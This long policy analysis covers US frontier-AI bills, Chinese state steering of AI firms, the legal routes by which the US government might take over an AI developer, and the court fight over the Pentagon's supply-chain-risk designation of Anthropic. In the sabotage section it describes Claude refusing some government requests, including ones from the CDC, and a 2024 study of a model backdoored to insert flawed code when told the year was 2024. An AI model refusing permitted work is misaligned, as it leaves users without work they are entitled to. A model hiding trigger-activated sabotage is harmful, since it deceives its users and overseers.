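By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, as Transformer explains in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

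| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main backer or status | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| Main difference | No binding federal safety standards | Approval required before an advanced model's release | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Other provisions | "Floor" preemption, which spares stricter state laws | | Liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties; power to require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

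The difference between blocking and approval matters most when a regulator is short of staff. If three companies finish models in the same month and the government has enough experts to examine only one, the other two could reach the public unexamined under a power to block, but would have to wait if each model needed approval. The MONITOR Act therefore makes developers wait when the regulator is slow, which was Sacks's objection to approval before release.

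The FRONTIER Act gives the government less to do in advance, but if the government can block without binding standards, developers might not know what would count as dangerous. Anthropic made the same complaint about the Fable letter. A statute would at least specify which office a company must deal with, and might give the company a clear route to court.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Inspectors who work inside a laboratory could notice a dangerous model during training, before it escaped or anyone copied it. The power to limit the growth of capabilities would let the government slow all American developers at once, so that none would fall behind the others, but it would not bind China. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, by which time a nine-month lead could have disappeared or grown much larger.

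None of the three would transfer ownership. A separate draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence, much as Hawley and Blumenthal's bill does. The Cairo Review treats the phrase as an early sign of contingency planning. Asking officials to study a takeover doesn't give them the power to carry one out, but it could mean a plan is ready when a crisis comes.

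### Chinese state steering

The Chinese government rarely needs to seize a technology company, because it has many other ways to influence one. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering". Officials require companies to register public AI services, and they can also open cybersecurity reviews or give informal instructions that a company would be unwise to ignore. In 2025, for example, regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying some Nvidia chips.

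Procurement gives the state a gentler form of influence. The body that oversees China's largest state-owned companies is pressing them to build computing centres, adopt AI and partner with private developers. The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, provides for the government to buy and lease computing power and coordinate its use nationwide. When chips are scarce, private laboratories have a reason to follow official priorities, because doing so may let them train models that their competitors cannot.

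The Chinese Communist Party also has its own ways to influence companies. Its constitution provides for a party branch in any company with at least three party members, and state investors sometimes take small stakes known as "golden shares". The terms of a stake can matter far more than its size. In 2021, state-backed investors bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors, whereas the American government got no director for its 10 per cent of Intel.

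Beijing also has reasons for restraint. China's developers depend on talented engineers, open research and commercial customers, and might lose all three if officials ran the companies. A law passed in 2025 reaffirmed the role of private companies in the economy. The Cairo Review predicts stricter measures only in circumstances such as a war over Taiwan, a serious AI accident, or an indispensable company resisting guidance. Even then, it predicts that Beijing would tighten licensing and control of computing power before taking formal ownership. This seems plausible, though outsiders see little of the informal pressure on developers and may underestimate how much already exists.

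On 16 October 2026, the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne, in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), reports that technology already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt. Open-source exports would get simpler licences. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk explains in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

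Unlike the Fable order, the Chinese draft excludes access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, though it covers the deployment of a restricted model abroad. An American could therefore use such a model over the internet while it ran in China, but its developer might need a licence to install it in a Malaysian data centre. Such a licensing requirement would give Beijing a say over some of the models that run on computing power Chinese companies rent abroad.

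### How each government reads the other

Washington and Beijing each tend to see preparation for war in measures the other calls safety or ordinary economic policy. According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts have seen the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic as proof that Washington won't let a company's values limit military use of AI. They can also point out that a former NSA director sits on OpenAI's board and that American chief executives have compared their products to nuclear weapons. If Beijing assumes that the companies speak for the state, such comparisons sound like official statements of intent.

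A party branch and the use of a state computing centre are weak evidence that the government controls a Chinese AI laboratory, because many ordinary Chinese companies, including furniture makers, would look like arms of the government by the same standard. American analysts nonetheless often treat Chinese developers as effectively nationalised.

It is disputed whether Chinese AI laboratories are deeply involved in the country's military industry. The Cairo Review sees no evidence that they are. But in January 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to Zhipu, alleging that its research helped to modernise the Chinese military, and that June an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was assisting China's military and intelligence services. Neither the department nor the official published enough evidence for outsiders to judge these allegations.

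The Chinese analysts have some basis for their view. The NSA reportedly used Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, with help from Anthropic engineers placed inside the agency. Under the June order, the same agency decides which new models officials should examine. Trump may have chosen the NSA because it has the best hackers in the government, but a Chinese official can't easily tell whether it wants 30 days with a model to protect American banks or to prepare an attack. Giving the job to CAISI, a civilian office that publishes some of its results, would cause less alarm, although CAISI would still need the NSA's help to recognise the most dangerous skills.

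The suspicion can also hurt American companies. The Fable order showed foreign customers that Washington could cut them off within hours, without warning or a published reason. A hospital in Brazil that had built its records system around Fable would have lost access to Fable for 18 days. Nobody in Washington or Beijing can switch off a Chinese model that the hospital has downloaded to its own computers, so a measure meant to protect the American lead may persuade some customers to use a weaker Chinese model.

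Chris Lehane of OpenAI has suggested that the United States use its lead to build an international body for AI safety, perhaps including China, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Members could start by giving each other advance notice of models that are unusually good at hacking and setting up a way to report accidents quickly. Each government would still have to trust that the other was not hiding its best model. But if Washington told Beijing about a test before Beijing's spies did, Beijing would have less reason to assume that the test was part of an attack.

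## What legal powers could the US government use to take over a developer?

A president who wanted to take over an AI developer would probably turn first to the Defense Production Act (DPA), which lets him direct private industry for national defence. But the Act no longer lets him take a company's property. Title II of the original 1950 law gave him that power. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let Title II expire in 1953, along with the parts on prices and wages, labour disputes and consumer loans. The remaining parts cover government orders (Title I), financial support (Title III), and information and agreements (Title VII).

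Congress has to keep renewing these parts of the Defense Production Act. It has done so at least 53 times, and the Act lapsed in October and November 2025. In September 2026, a stopgap budget law extended it to 11 December, according to the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. The Act was therefore still in force in early December. A few sections never expire, including the one on voluntary agreements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*.

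The Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* notes that Congress has also widened the Act's definition of national defence. The definition now covers energy production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure as well as weapons, so a president could easily apply it to frontier AI.

### Orders a company can't refuse

Under Title I of the Defense Production Act, the government can put its orders ahead of everyone else's. If the Pentagon placed such an order for a tenth of a developer's computing capacity, the developer would have to serve the Pentagon before its other customers. Agencies regularly place these orders, including for software, and few lawyers dispute their authority to do so.

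Title I also lets the president require a company to accept a contract, and lets him "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. The government used this power to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War. A president might now use it to move advanced chips or data-centre capacity from one developer to another, which could stop a company training new models without changing who owns it. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) says that the president must find that a material is scarce and essential to defence, and that he cannot otherwise meet defence needs without serious disruption to the civilian market. The text of the Act requires these findings only for controls on a material's general distribution to civilians, though advanced chips would probably meet the test anyway.

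Anyone who wilfully disobeys an order under Title I can be fined up to $10,000 and imprisoned for up to a year. A frontier developer could easily pay the fine, but its chief executive might worry about the prison term.

Lawyers disagree about whether the government can use Title I of the Defense Production Act to demand something a company doesn't sell. After Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, Rozenshtein (2026) considered two such demands in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*.

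In the milder case, the government wants the existing model without the developer's contractual limits on its use. The government could argue that the weights are the same and only the terms of sale have changed. The developer could reply that the limits are part of its service and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted version to anyone. Commerce Department rules allow a company to reject a priority order for an item it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its usual terms, unless the department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

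In the other case, the government orders the developer to retrain its model so that it no longer refuses certain requests. A retrained model looks much more like a new product. Some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, believe they can make companies accept contracts for products they don't normally make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the appeals court for the armed forces, replies that if Congress had meant this, it should have said so clearly in the Act. He still describes the Act, in CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century*, as a way to mobilise the whole of industry, with substantial uses in AI.

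The government's best reply to Baker is that the Act defines "services" to include the development of a critical technology item. But the Supreme Court has become suspicious of large powers that officials find in vague statutes. The closest precedent, under a different law, also favours the developer. In 2016 a magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone, because Congress had chosen not to give the government that power. A developer could also argue that training a model is a form of expression, so forcing it to retrain one would violate the First Amendment, though no court has settled that question.

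An order to retrain would also be hard to enforce. A judge can see whether a factory has delivered 1,000 shells, but would struggle to tell whether engineers had honestly tried and failed to make a model more obedient. The government might prefer to demand the weights and do the retraining itself. The Act's definition of "materials" covers products and related technical information, which arguably includes weights, but nobody has tested this in court. If a court agreed, the government could get most of what it would gain by owning the company, but not the staff.

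The House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 in April 2026 for a bill that would renew the Act until 2031 and confine Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The president declares national emergencies himself, so this restriction is weaker than it sounds.

### Money, reports and agreements

Title III lets the government make purchases and offer loans, loan guarantees and subsidies. In 2026 the Trump administration used Title III money for energy projects, including a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). A president could use Title III to help build a secure data centre, but a developer could turn the money down.

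Title III is also a poor way to buy a company. The Act doesn't mention taking shares, and an article in Lawfare finds no clear basis in it for doing so. The fund that pays for Title III can carry over at most $750 million in unspent money each year, and subsidies and purchases of more than $50 million in total for a single shortage normally need an act of Congress.

Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the president demand information needed to administer the Act or to study whether industry can support national defence. President Biden used it in October 2023 to require reports from any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The company had to report its training plans, who owned the weights, how it protected them, and the results of its safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report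 their size and location. Companies were due to begin sharing safety test results early in 2024 (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not finalised the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025.

Republicans had called the reporting requirement overreach, arguing that a law about industrial production doesn't authorise the government to monitor the safety of commercial software. No court ruled on this argument. Trump revoked the order, but the Act still allows a president to demand information, so his successor could restore the requirement in a day.

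The Defense Production Act's section on voluntary agreements shields companies from antitrust claims when they carry out a government-approved plan, but it doesn't compel them to take part. In June 2026 Trump told Hegseth to use it to increase weapons production, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Taps Defense Act to Boost Stockpiles Worn by Iran War* (2026). Developers could use the same protection to pool their research in the kind of joint venture Aschenbrenner expected. They might also try to use it for an agreement to slow AI development. That would be an odd use of a law meant to increase production, but the text requires only that an agreement help provide for the national defence.

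### The steel seizure case

On 8 April 1952, hours before a nationwide steel strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. American troops were fighting in Korea, and Truman said a stoppage would endanger them. The companies' presidents kept running the mills under government orders. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that the seizure was unlawful.

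Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president's power must come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and that being commander in chief did not entitle Truman to take private property to keep production going. Two statutes, including the DPA, allowed seizures at the time. The government admitted it had not met their conditions, and called the DPA's procedure too cumbersome for the emergency. In 1947, Congress had also considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize plants in labour disputes.

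Lawyers now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which judges a president's action by what Congress has said about it. The table applies his three categories to a president who orders officials to take over a frontier developer's offices, weights and computing contracts.

| What Congress has done | Strength of the president's power | The takeover of a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised the action | Greatest | Congress passes a law permitting it. The company can object only that the law, or the way officials apply it, violates the Constitution |
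| Said nothing | Uncertain: a "zone of twilight" | The president argues that Congress has never considered the seizure of an AI company |
| Opposed the action, openly or by implication | "Lowest ebb" | The company argues that Congress has limited seizures to particular cases and let the DPA's general power expire |

Jackson put Truman's seizure in the last category. A president who seized an AI company without a new law would probably fall into it too, and would have a weaker case than Truman because the DPA's power to take property no longer exists. The case would be weaker still if Congress had recently voted down a proposal to nationalise developers.

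A president's lawyers might cite a 1981 case in which the Supreme Court upheld President Carter's agreement to free the American hostages in Iran. The agreement suspended Americans' lawsuits against Iran. No statute expressly allowed this, but the Court found that Congress had long accepted similar settlements. Congress has no comparable record of accepting peacetime seizures of software companies.

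One old seizure power survives in the 1948 draft law. The president may order goods that Congress has authorised the government to buy exclusively for the armed forces, and if a company refuses to supply them, he may take over its "plant, mine, or other facility". A president could order a military version of a model and wait for the developer to refuse. But he would have to show that a model counts as goods, and that Congress had authorised its purchase for the armed forces alone. The developer may also rent its computers from Amazon or Google, in which case the facility he most needs would belong to a company that has not refused an order.

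Once a statute authorises it, a takeover can happen quickly. In 2008 Congress gave a federal agency new powers over the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and the agency took control of them less than six weeks later.

The Supreme Court ruled on the steel mills within eight weeks of their seizure, and the owners got back mills that worked much as before. Eight weeks of government access to a developer's weights and research notes would be harder to undo, because officials would still know what they had learned even if a court ordered them to delete their copies.

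### What would the government have to pay?

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation", which courts usually interpret as fair market value, or what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller at the time of the taking. Courts measure the owner's loss, so the government doesn't have to pay more for a company because it believes the company will decide the balance of power.

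Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) described Anthropic as a $380 billion company in February 2026. Investors were discussing much higher valuations by June, but the February figure is enough to show how the rules work. The other figures in the table are invented.

| Situation before the takeover | Compensation |
|---|---|
| Investors value the company at $380 billion | $380 billion |
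| The government thinks control is worth $2 trillion to the country | $380 billion |
| News of the planned takeover cuts the value to $300 billion | $380 billion, because courts ignore changes that the taking itself causes |
| A safety law for all developers has already cut the value to $250 billion | $250 billion, unless the owners prove that the law was part of the takeover |

A payment of $380 billion would be more than 12 times the $30.4 billion that the Defense Department requested for all DPA activities in its 2027 budget. If the government paid a year late and a court set interest at 4 per cent, it would owe another $15.2 billion.

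In the example in the table's last row, strict rules would save the government $130 billion on the purchase, even if they did nothing for safety. A government that intends to buy a developer therefore has a reason to regulate it first. The owners would certainly argue that the regulation and the purchase were one plan, and a judge would have to work out what officials had intended.

A developer's market value reflects an expectation that most of its researchers will stay, so the government would be paying partly for them. But the Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour, so they could resign the day after the takeover.

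If the government took only a copy of the weights, the first dispute would be over whether it had taken property. According to an article in Lawfare, it is unclear whether the Takings Clause covers intellectual property, and it may not cover patents. Weights are more like trade secrets, which the Supreme Court held in 1984 can be property under the clause. But in the same case, which concerned pesticide data, the Court ruled that a company had no claim to compensation if it had handed over the data knowing that the government might use or disclose them. The unpublished terms on which developers give their models to federal testers could therefore affect any later claim for compensation.

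Paying for the company would not make an unauthorised seizure legal. In the steel case, the government argued that the owners could sue for compensation. The Court was not persuaded, and doubted that the owners could recover anything for an unlawful taking.

### Export controls and emergency powers

The Commerce Department used export law to issue its June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The department can use this power very quickly. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export bureau, told Congress in July that no other agency had reviewed the order and that none needed to (S&P Global, 2026). Congress has also exempted most export decisions from the law normally used to challenge agencies in court, so a company would have to argue that officials violated the Constitution or went beyond the statute.

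The government has a stronger case for controlling the export of a model's weights than for controlling its use. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to send the weights of the most powerful unpublished models to many countries. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply.

Sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee can count as an export, so requiring a licence to export weights and training code could prevent much of a laboratory's staff from working on them. That would give the government great leverage over the laboratory, but export law doesn't authorise officials to appoint its managers, take its shares or tell it what to build.

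The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president freeze property and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, once he has declared an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. He could use it to stop a foreign fund from investing in a developer or a Chinese company from buying its services. Anthropic has investors from Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, and a president might claim that their stakes gave him power over the company itself, though that would stretch the law a long way. Even then, a freeze would not transfer ownership, and the Act allows confiscation only from foreigners involved in hostilities or attacks against the United States.

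The Act also exempts "informational materials" such as books and films, and federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked Trump's first restrictions on TikTok. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answers are exempt too. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act does not authorise tariffs. *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that three of the justices found no national security exception to the rule that Congress must grant large powers in clear words. That reasoning would also count against a broad reading of the DPA.

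### Could the government make AI research secret?

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office shows sensitive patent applications to defence agencies. If an agency believes publication would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and issues a secrecy order, which forbids the inventor to disclose the invention. The inventor can claim compensation. Thousands of these orders are in force, some on inventions the government did not fund. In 1978 the office issued an order to George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had designed an encryption device, but lifted it within months after protests. The law does not cover inventors who never apply for a patent, so an AI company can avoid an order by keeping a valuable training method to itself.

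The rules for nuclear data cover private ideas even if nobody has submitted them to the government, so they could apply to an AI model that worked out how to build a nuclear bomb. They don't cover a better way to train a model. Ordinary classification doesn't either, because the current executive order lets officials classify only information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it. A developer that signs a classified contract accepts secrecy for that work, but the president would need a new law from Congress to impose secrecy, backed by criminal penalties, on the rest of the company's research.

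Such a law would face First Amendment objections. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case when another publication printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether nuclear secrecy rules are constitutional when applied to privately gathered information. A rule for AI would be harder to defend, because the same training method might improve a cyberweapon, a translation program and a tool for reading X-rays. Congress would have a better chance with a narrow rule, such as one covering only the weights of models that exceeded a defined danger threshold.

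### With and without Congress

| Step | Could a president do it under existing law? |
|---|---|
| Put government work first in a developer's queue | Yes, while Title I is in force |
| Require reports on training and safety tests | Probably, though no court has ruled |
| Remove a developer's contractual limits on use | Disputed |
| Force a developer to retrain its model | Probably not |
| Control the export of weights | Yes |
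| Stop foreigners from using a model | Disputed |
| Buy shares from a willing company | Only with money Congress has provided for a suitable purpose |
| Make private research secret | Only for government work, patent applications and nuclear data; otherwise it needs a statute |
| Take over a developer against its will | Almost certainly not; it needs a statute and compensation |

A president is therefore more likely to get shares or influence by agreement than by seizure. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* notes that, unlike Truman, the Trump administration has so far taken stakes only with the companies' consent, though some may have consented under duress. A legally doubtful power can still help the government get that consent. Anthropic lost its best product to an export order that many lawyers thought invalid, and it made its commitments to the government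 less than three weeks later, long before a court could have ruled on the order.

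## What did the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic show?

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop two limits on how the armed forces could use its Claude models. When Anthropic refused, he declared the company a supply-chain risk. This designation bars a supplier's products from defence work on the grounds that they endanger national security. Anthropic challenged the decision in two federal courts. In August, one ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its public statements, but in September the other ruled that the government had acted lawfully.

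### Two limits in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The terms prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could choose and attack a target without a human decision.

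Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits. It could not see what the armed forces asked Claude to do, so it might never have known if an officer had broken the terms. It also could not alter or shut down a model already running on their systems.

In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

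Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He did not say the models were unsafe. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. He threatened that if it refused, he might either designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off, or use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

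### The orders

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump used a social media post to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that already relied on it, such as the Pentagon, had six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened it with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during the transition.

About an hour later, Hegseth posted an order of his own. He told the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have forced Amazon to choose between Anthropic, which it supplies with computing power, and the Pentagon, which buys its cloud services. A frontier developer that lost its computing suppliers could hardly stay in business. The government's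 lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed such a ban.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received it the next day. The designation relied on a four-page memo written on 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. Michael described an "unacceptable national security threat" in the memo. On the morning of 4 March, he emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

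### Can a supplier be both essential and dangerous?

Hegseth's two threats seem to contradict each other. To use the DPA, he would have had to treat Claude as so important to national defence that Anthropic must supply it, but to exclude the company he had to find that using Claude put national defence at risk. The district court judge, Rita Lin, took the contradiction as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage.

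The government argues that military decisions must not depend on a supplier's permission. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that the armed forces needed full access to the models and must keep operational control, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of an essential technology. On this view, the threats to compel Anthropic to drop its limits and to exclude it as a supplier had the same purpose. The risk from a supplier's limits also grows as the military comes to depend more on its product.

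This explains why the Pentagon might refuse to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms, but not why it would fear sabotage. An official who thought Anthropic might secretly corrupt its models would be unlikely to force it to supply more of them. Hegseth's ultimatum is also hard to reconcile with that fear, because he offered to leave the company alone if it signed, which a company planning sabotage would have done.

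The complaint about a veto had some basis. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for permission to exceed one of the limits. Officers are supposed to keep to contracts, so a limit can delay an operation even if the supplier cannot switch the model off. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive, talking to another supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. But Amodei had told the Pentagon before the orders that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop it.

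### Two laws

Hegseth made the designation under two statutes, which is why Anthropic had to go to two courts. The first dates from 2010, when Congress was worried that foreign-made components left military networks open to attack. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which the legal blog Notice & Comment describes as rarely used. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) sets out its terms. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.)

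| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage an information technology product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Required written findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same two findings, and the types of exclusion the agency may use |
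| Steps before exclusion | Consult procurement officials; get a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence; tell Congress which milder measures the Pentagon considered | Give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, unless an urgent security interest justifies delay |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, within 60 days |

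The government has an easier case under the 2018 Act because the Act refers to a "person" rather than an "adversary", and a company that openly argues over a contract is not obviously an adversary. The Act also uses "manipulate", which can mean simply to control or alter something, whereas "subvert" in the other statute implies undermining it. The two courts could therefore have reached different results under the two statutes without contradicting each other. But they also disagreed about why the government had acted, which doesn't depend on either definition.

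### The first rulings

Judge Lin, whom President Biden appointed, ruled first. On 26 March she issued a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. It suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the designation under the 2010 law, because she found them probably unlawful. The Pentagon could still stop using Claude and move to other suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency suspension of the injunction. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

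On 8 April, three judges of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm but agreed only to a faster hearing, as Metz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The United States was fighting Iran at the time, and in their order, quoted by MeriTalk, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of how the Pentagon obtained vital AI "during an active military conflict".

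Anthropic had estimated that all the measures together could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. But by April, Lin had suspended the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' dealings with the company. The remaining designation stopped contractors from using Claude on defence contracts, but not on work for other customers.

### Did Anthropic pose a risk?

Lin gave her final judgment on 27 August (Fortune, 2026). The government had changed its account of the danger during the case. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and he repeated the warning in a declaration to the court on 17 March. Anthropic then explained that it had no access to models on military systems. In his next declaration, a week later, Michael discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers were arguing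 that Anthropic might "poison" a future version before delivering it.

The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test every new version of Claude before anyone uses it in operations, and the government offered no evidence that these tests would miss a hidden change. They might miss one, because Anthropic's own researchers showed in 2024 that a model could learn to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and insert flaws when told that it was 2024. But any developer could train a model to do this, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's remaining argument was that it distrusted Anthropic, and Lin found no "articulable basis" for believing that the company would sabotage its own product.

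On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk. He began with Claude's training, in which Anthropic teaches it to refuse some tasks and to follow a written set of principles. These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and the dispute over the military operation had left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform as intended. At the hearing in May, Katsas had dismissed the tests of the current model, saying that the armed forces would soon need another and that "AI three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

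Lin also looked at a case from 2025 in which Claude declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model rather than the version for national security customers. Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem, and Lin found no sign of malice.

Lin asked whether Anthropic was likely to sabotage Claude, while the majority was willing to count the risk that Claude would not do what the Pentagon wanted. The evidence for the second risk is much better, because a company that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests may well produce one that refuses a lawful military request. But that doesn't mean Congress intended the 2018 Act to cover that risk.

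Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding that the law did not authorise the exclusion. At the hearing she had said that she saw no evidence of maliciousness and called the designation "a spectacular overreach". Her reading fits the start of the definition, since sabotage and malicious additions both require bad intent. The majority gave more weight to the phrase "otherwise manipulate". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat. CCIA, a technology trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk.

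That complaint is reasonable, because all software suppliers decide what their products will and won't do. If such a decision can count as manipulation, the definition excludes very little, and suppliers' main remaining protection is the rule that officials must find milder measures inadequate. An obvious milder measure was to stop buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The government told Lin that ordinary procurement rules would not cover Anthropic's work as a subcontractor. She replied that Michael's memo had not mentioned this problem, and that existing rules already seemed to address it.

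### Was it punishment for speech?

The First Amendment forbids the government from punishing people, including its suppliers, for what they say about public questions. Both courts agreed that the amendment protected Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety and that the exclusion harmed the company. They disagreed about whether the advocacy had caused the exclusion.

Katsas found no causal connection between Anthropic's advocacy and the Pentagon's action. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces his argument, which rests on the order of events. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a large contract in 2025. When Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for safeguards on AI weapons, the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted only when he refused the clause. Katsas did not defend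 the remarks about "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "virtue-signaling" in Hegseth's post, but thought the post was mainly about the contract.

Lin drew the opposite conclusion from much of the same evidence. She noted that the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits for two years and that nobody had suggested a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers. Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment the day after Amodei's public statement, before officials had prepared the formal findings. In his memo, Michael gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason its risk level had risen.

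The order of events can't settle the question, because Amodei's statement of 26 February both refused a contract term and publicly criticised the government. The ultimatum supports Katsas, since Hegseth made it before that statement and asked Anthropic to sign, not to keep quiet. Michael's memo supports Lin, because an official who cared only about the contract would have had no reason to treat press coverage as a security risk. The government probably had both motives.

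When the government has mixed motives, the outcome depends largely on who has to prove what. Lin found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial motive, so the government had to show that it would have taken the same steps anyway. She held that it had not. Katsas found that Anthropic had failed to prove that its speech caused the exclusion, so the government did not have to show that it would have acted the same way regardless.

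The two courts were also judging different measures. Lin considered the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. Cutting off the Treasury's chatbot seems more like a punishment than a way to protect a weapon from sabotage. The D.C. Circuit had to decide only whether the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own supply chain.

### How much did the judges defer?

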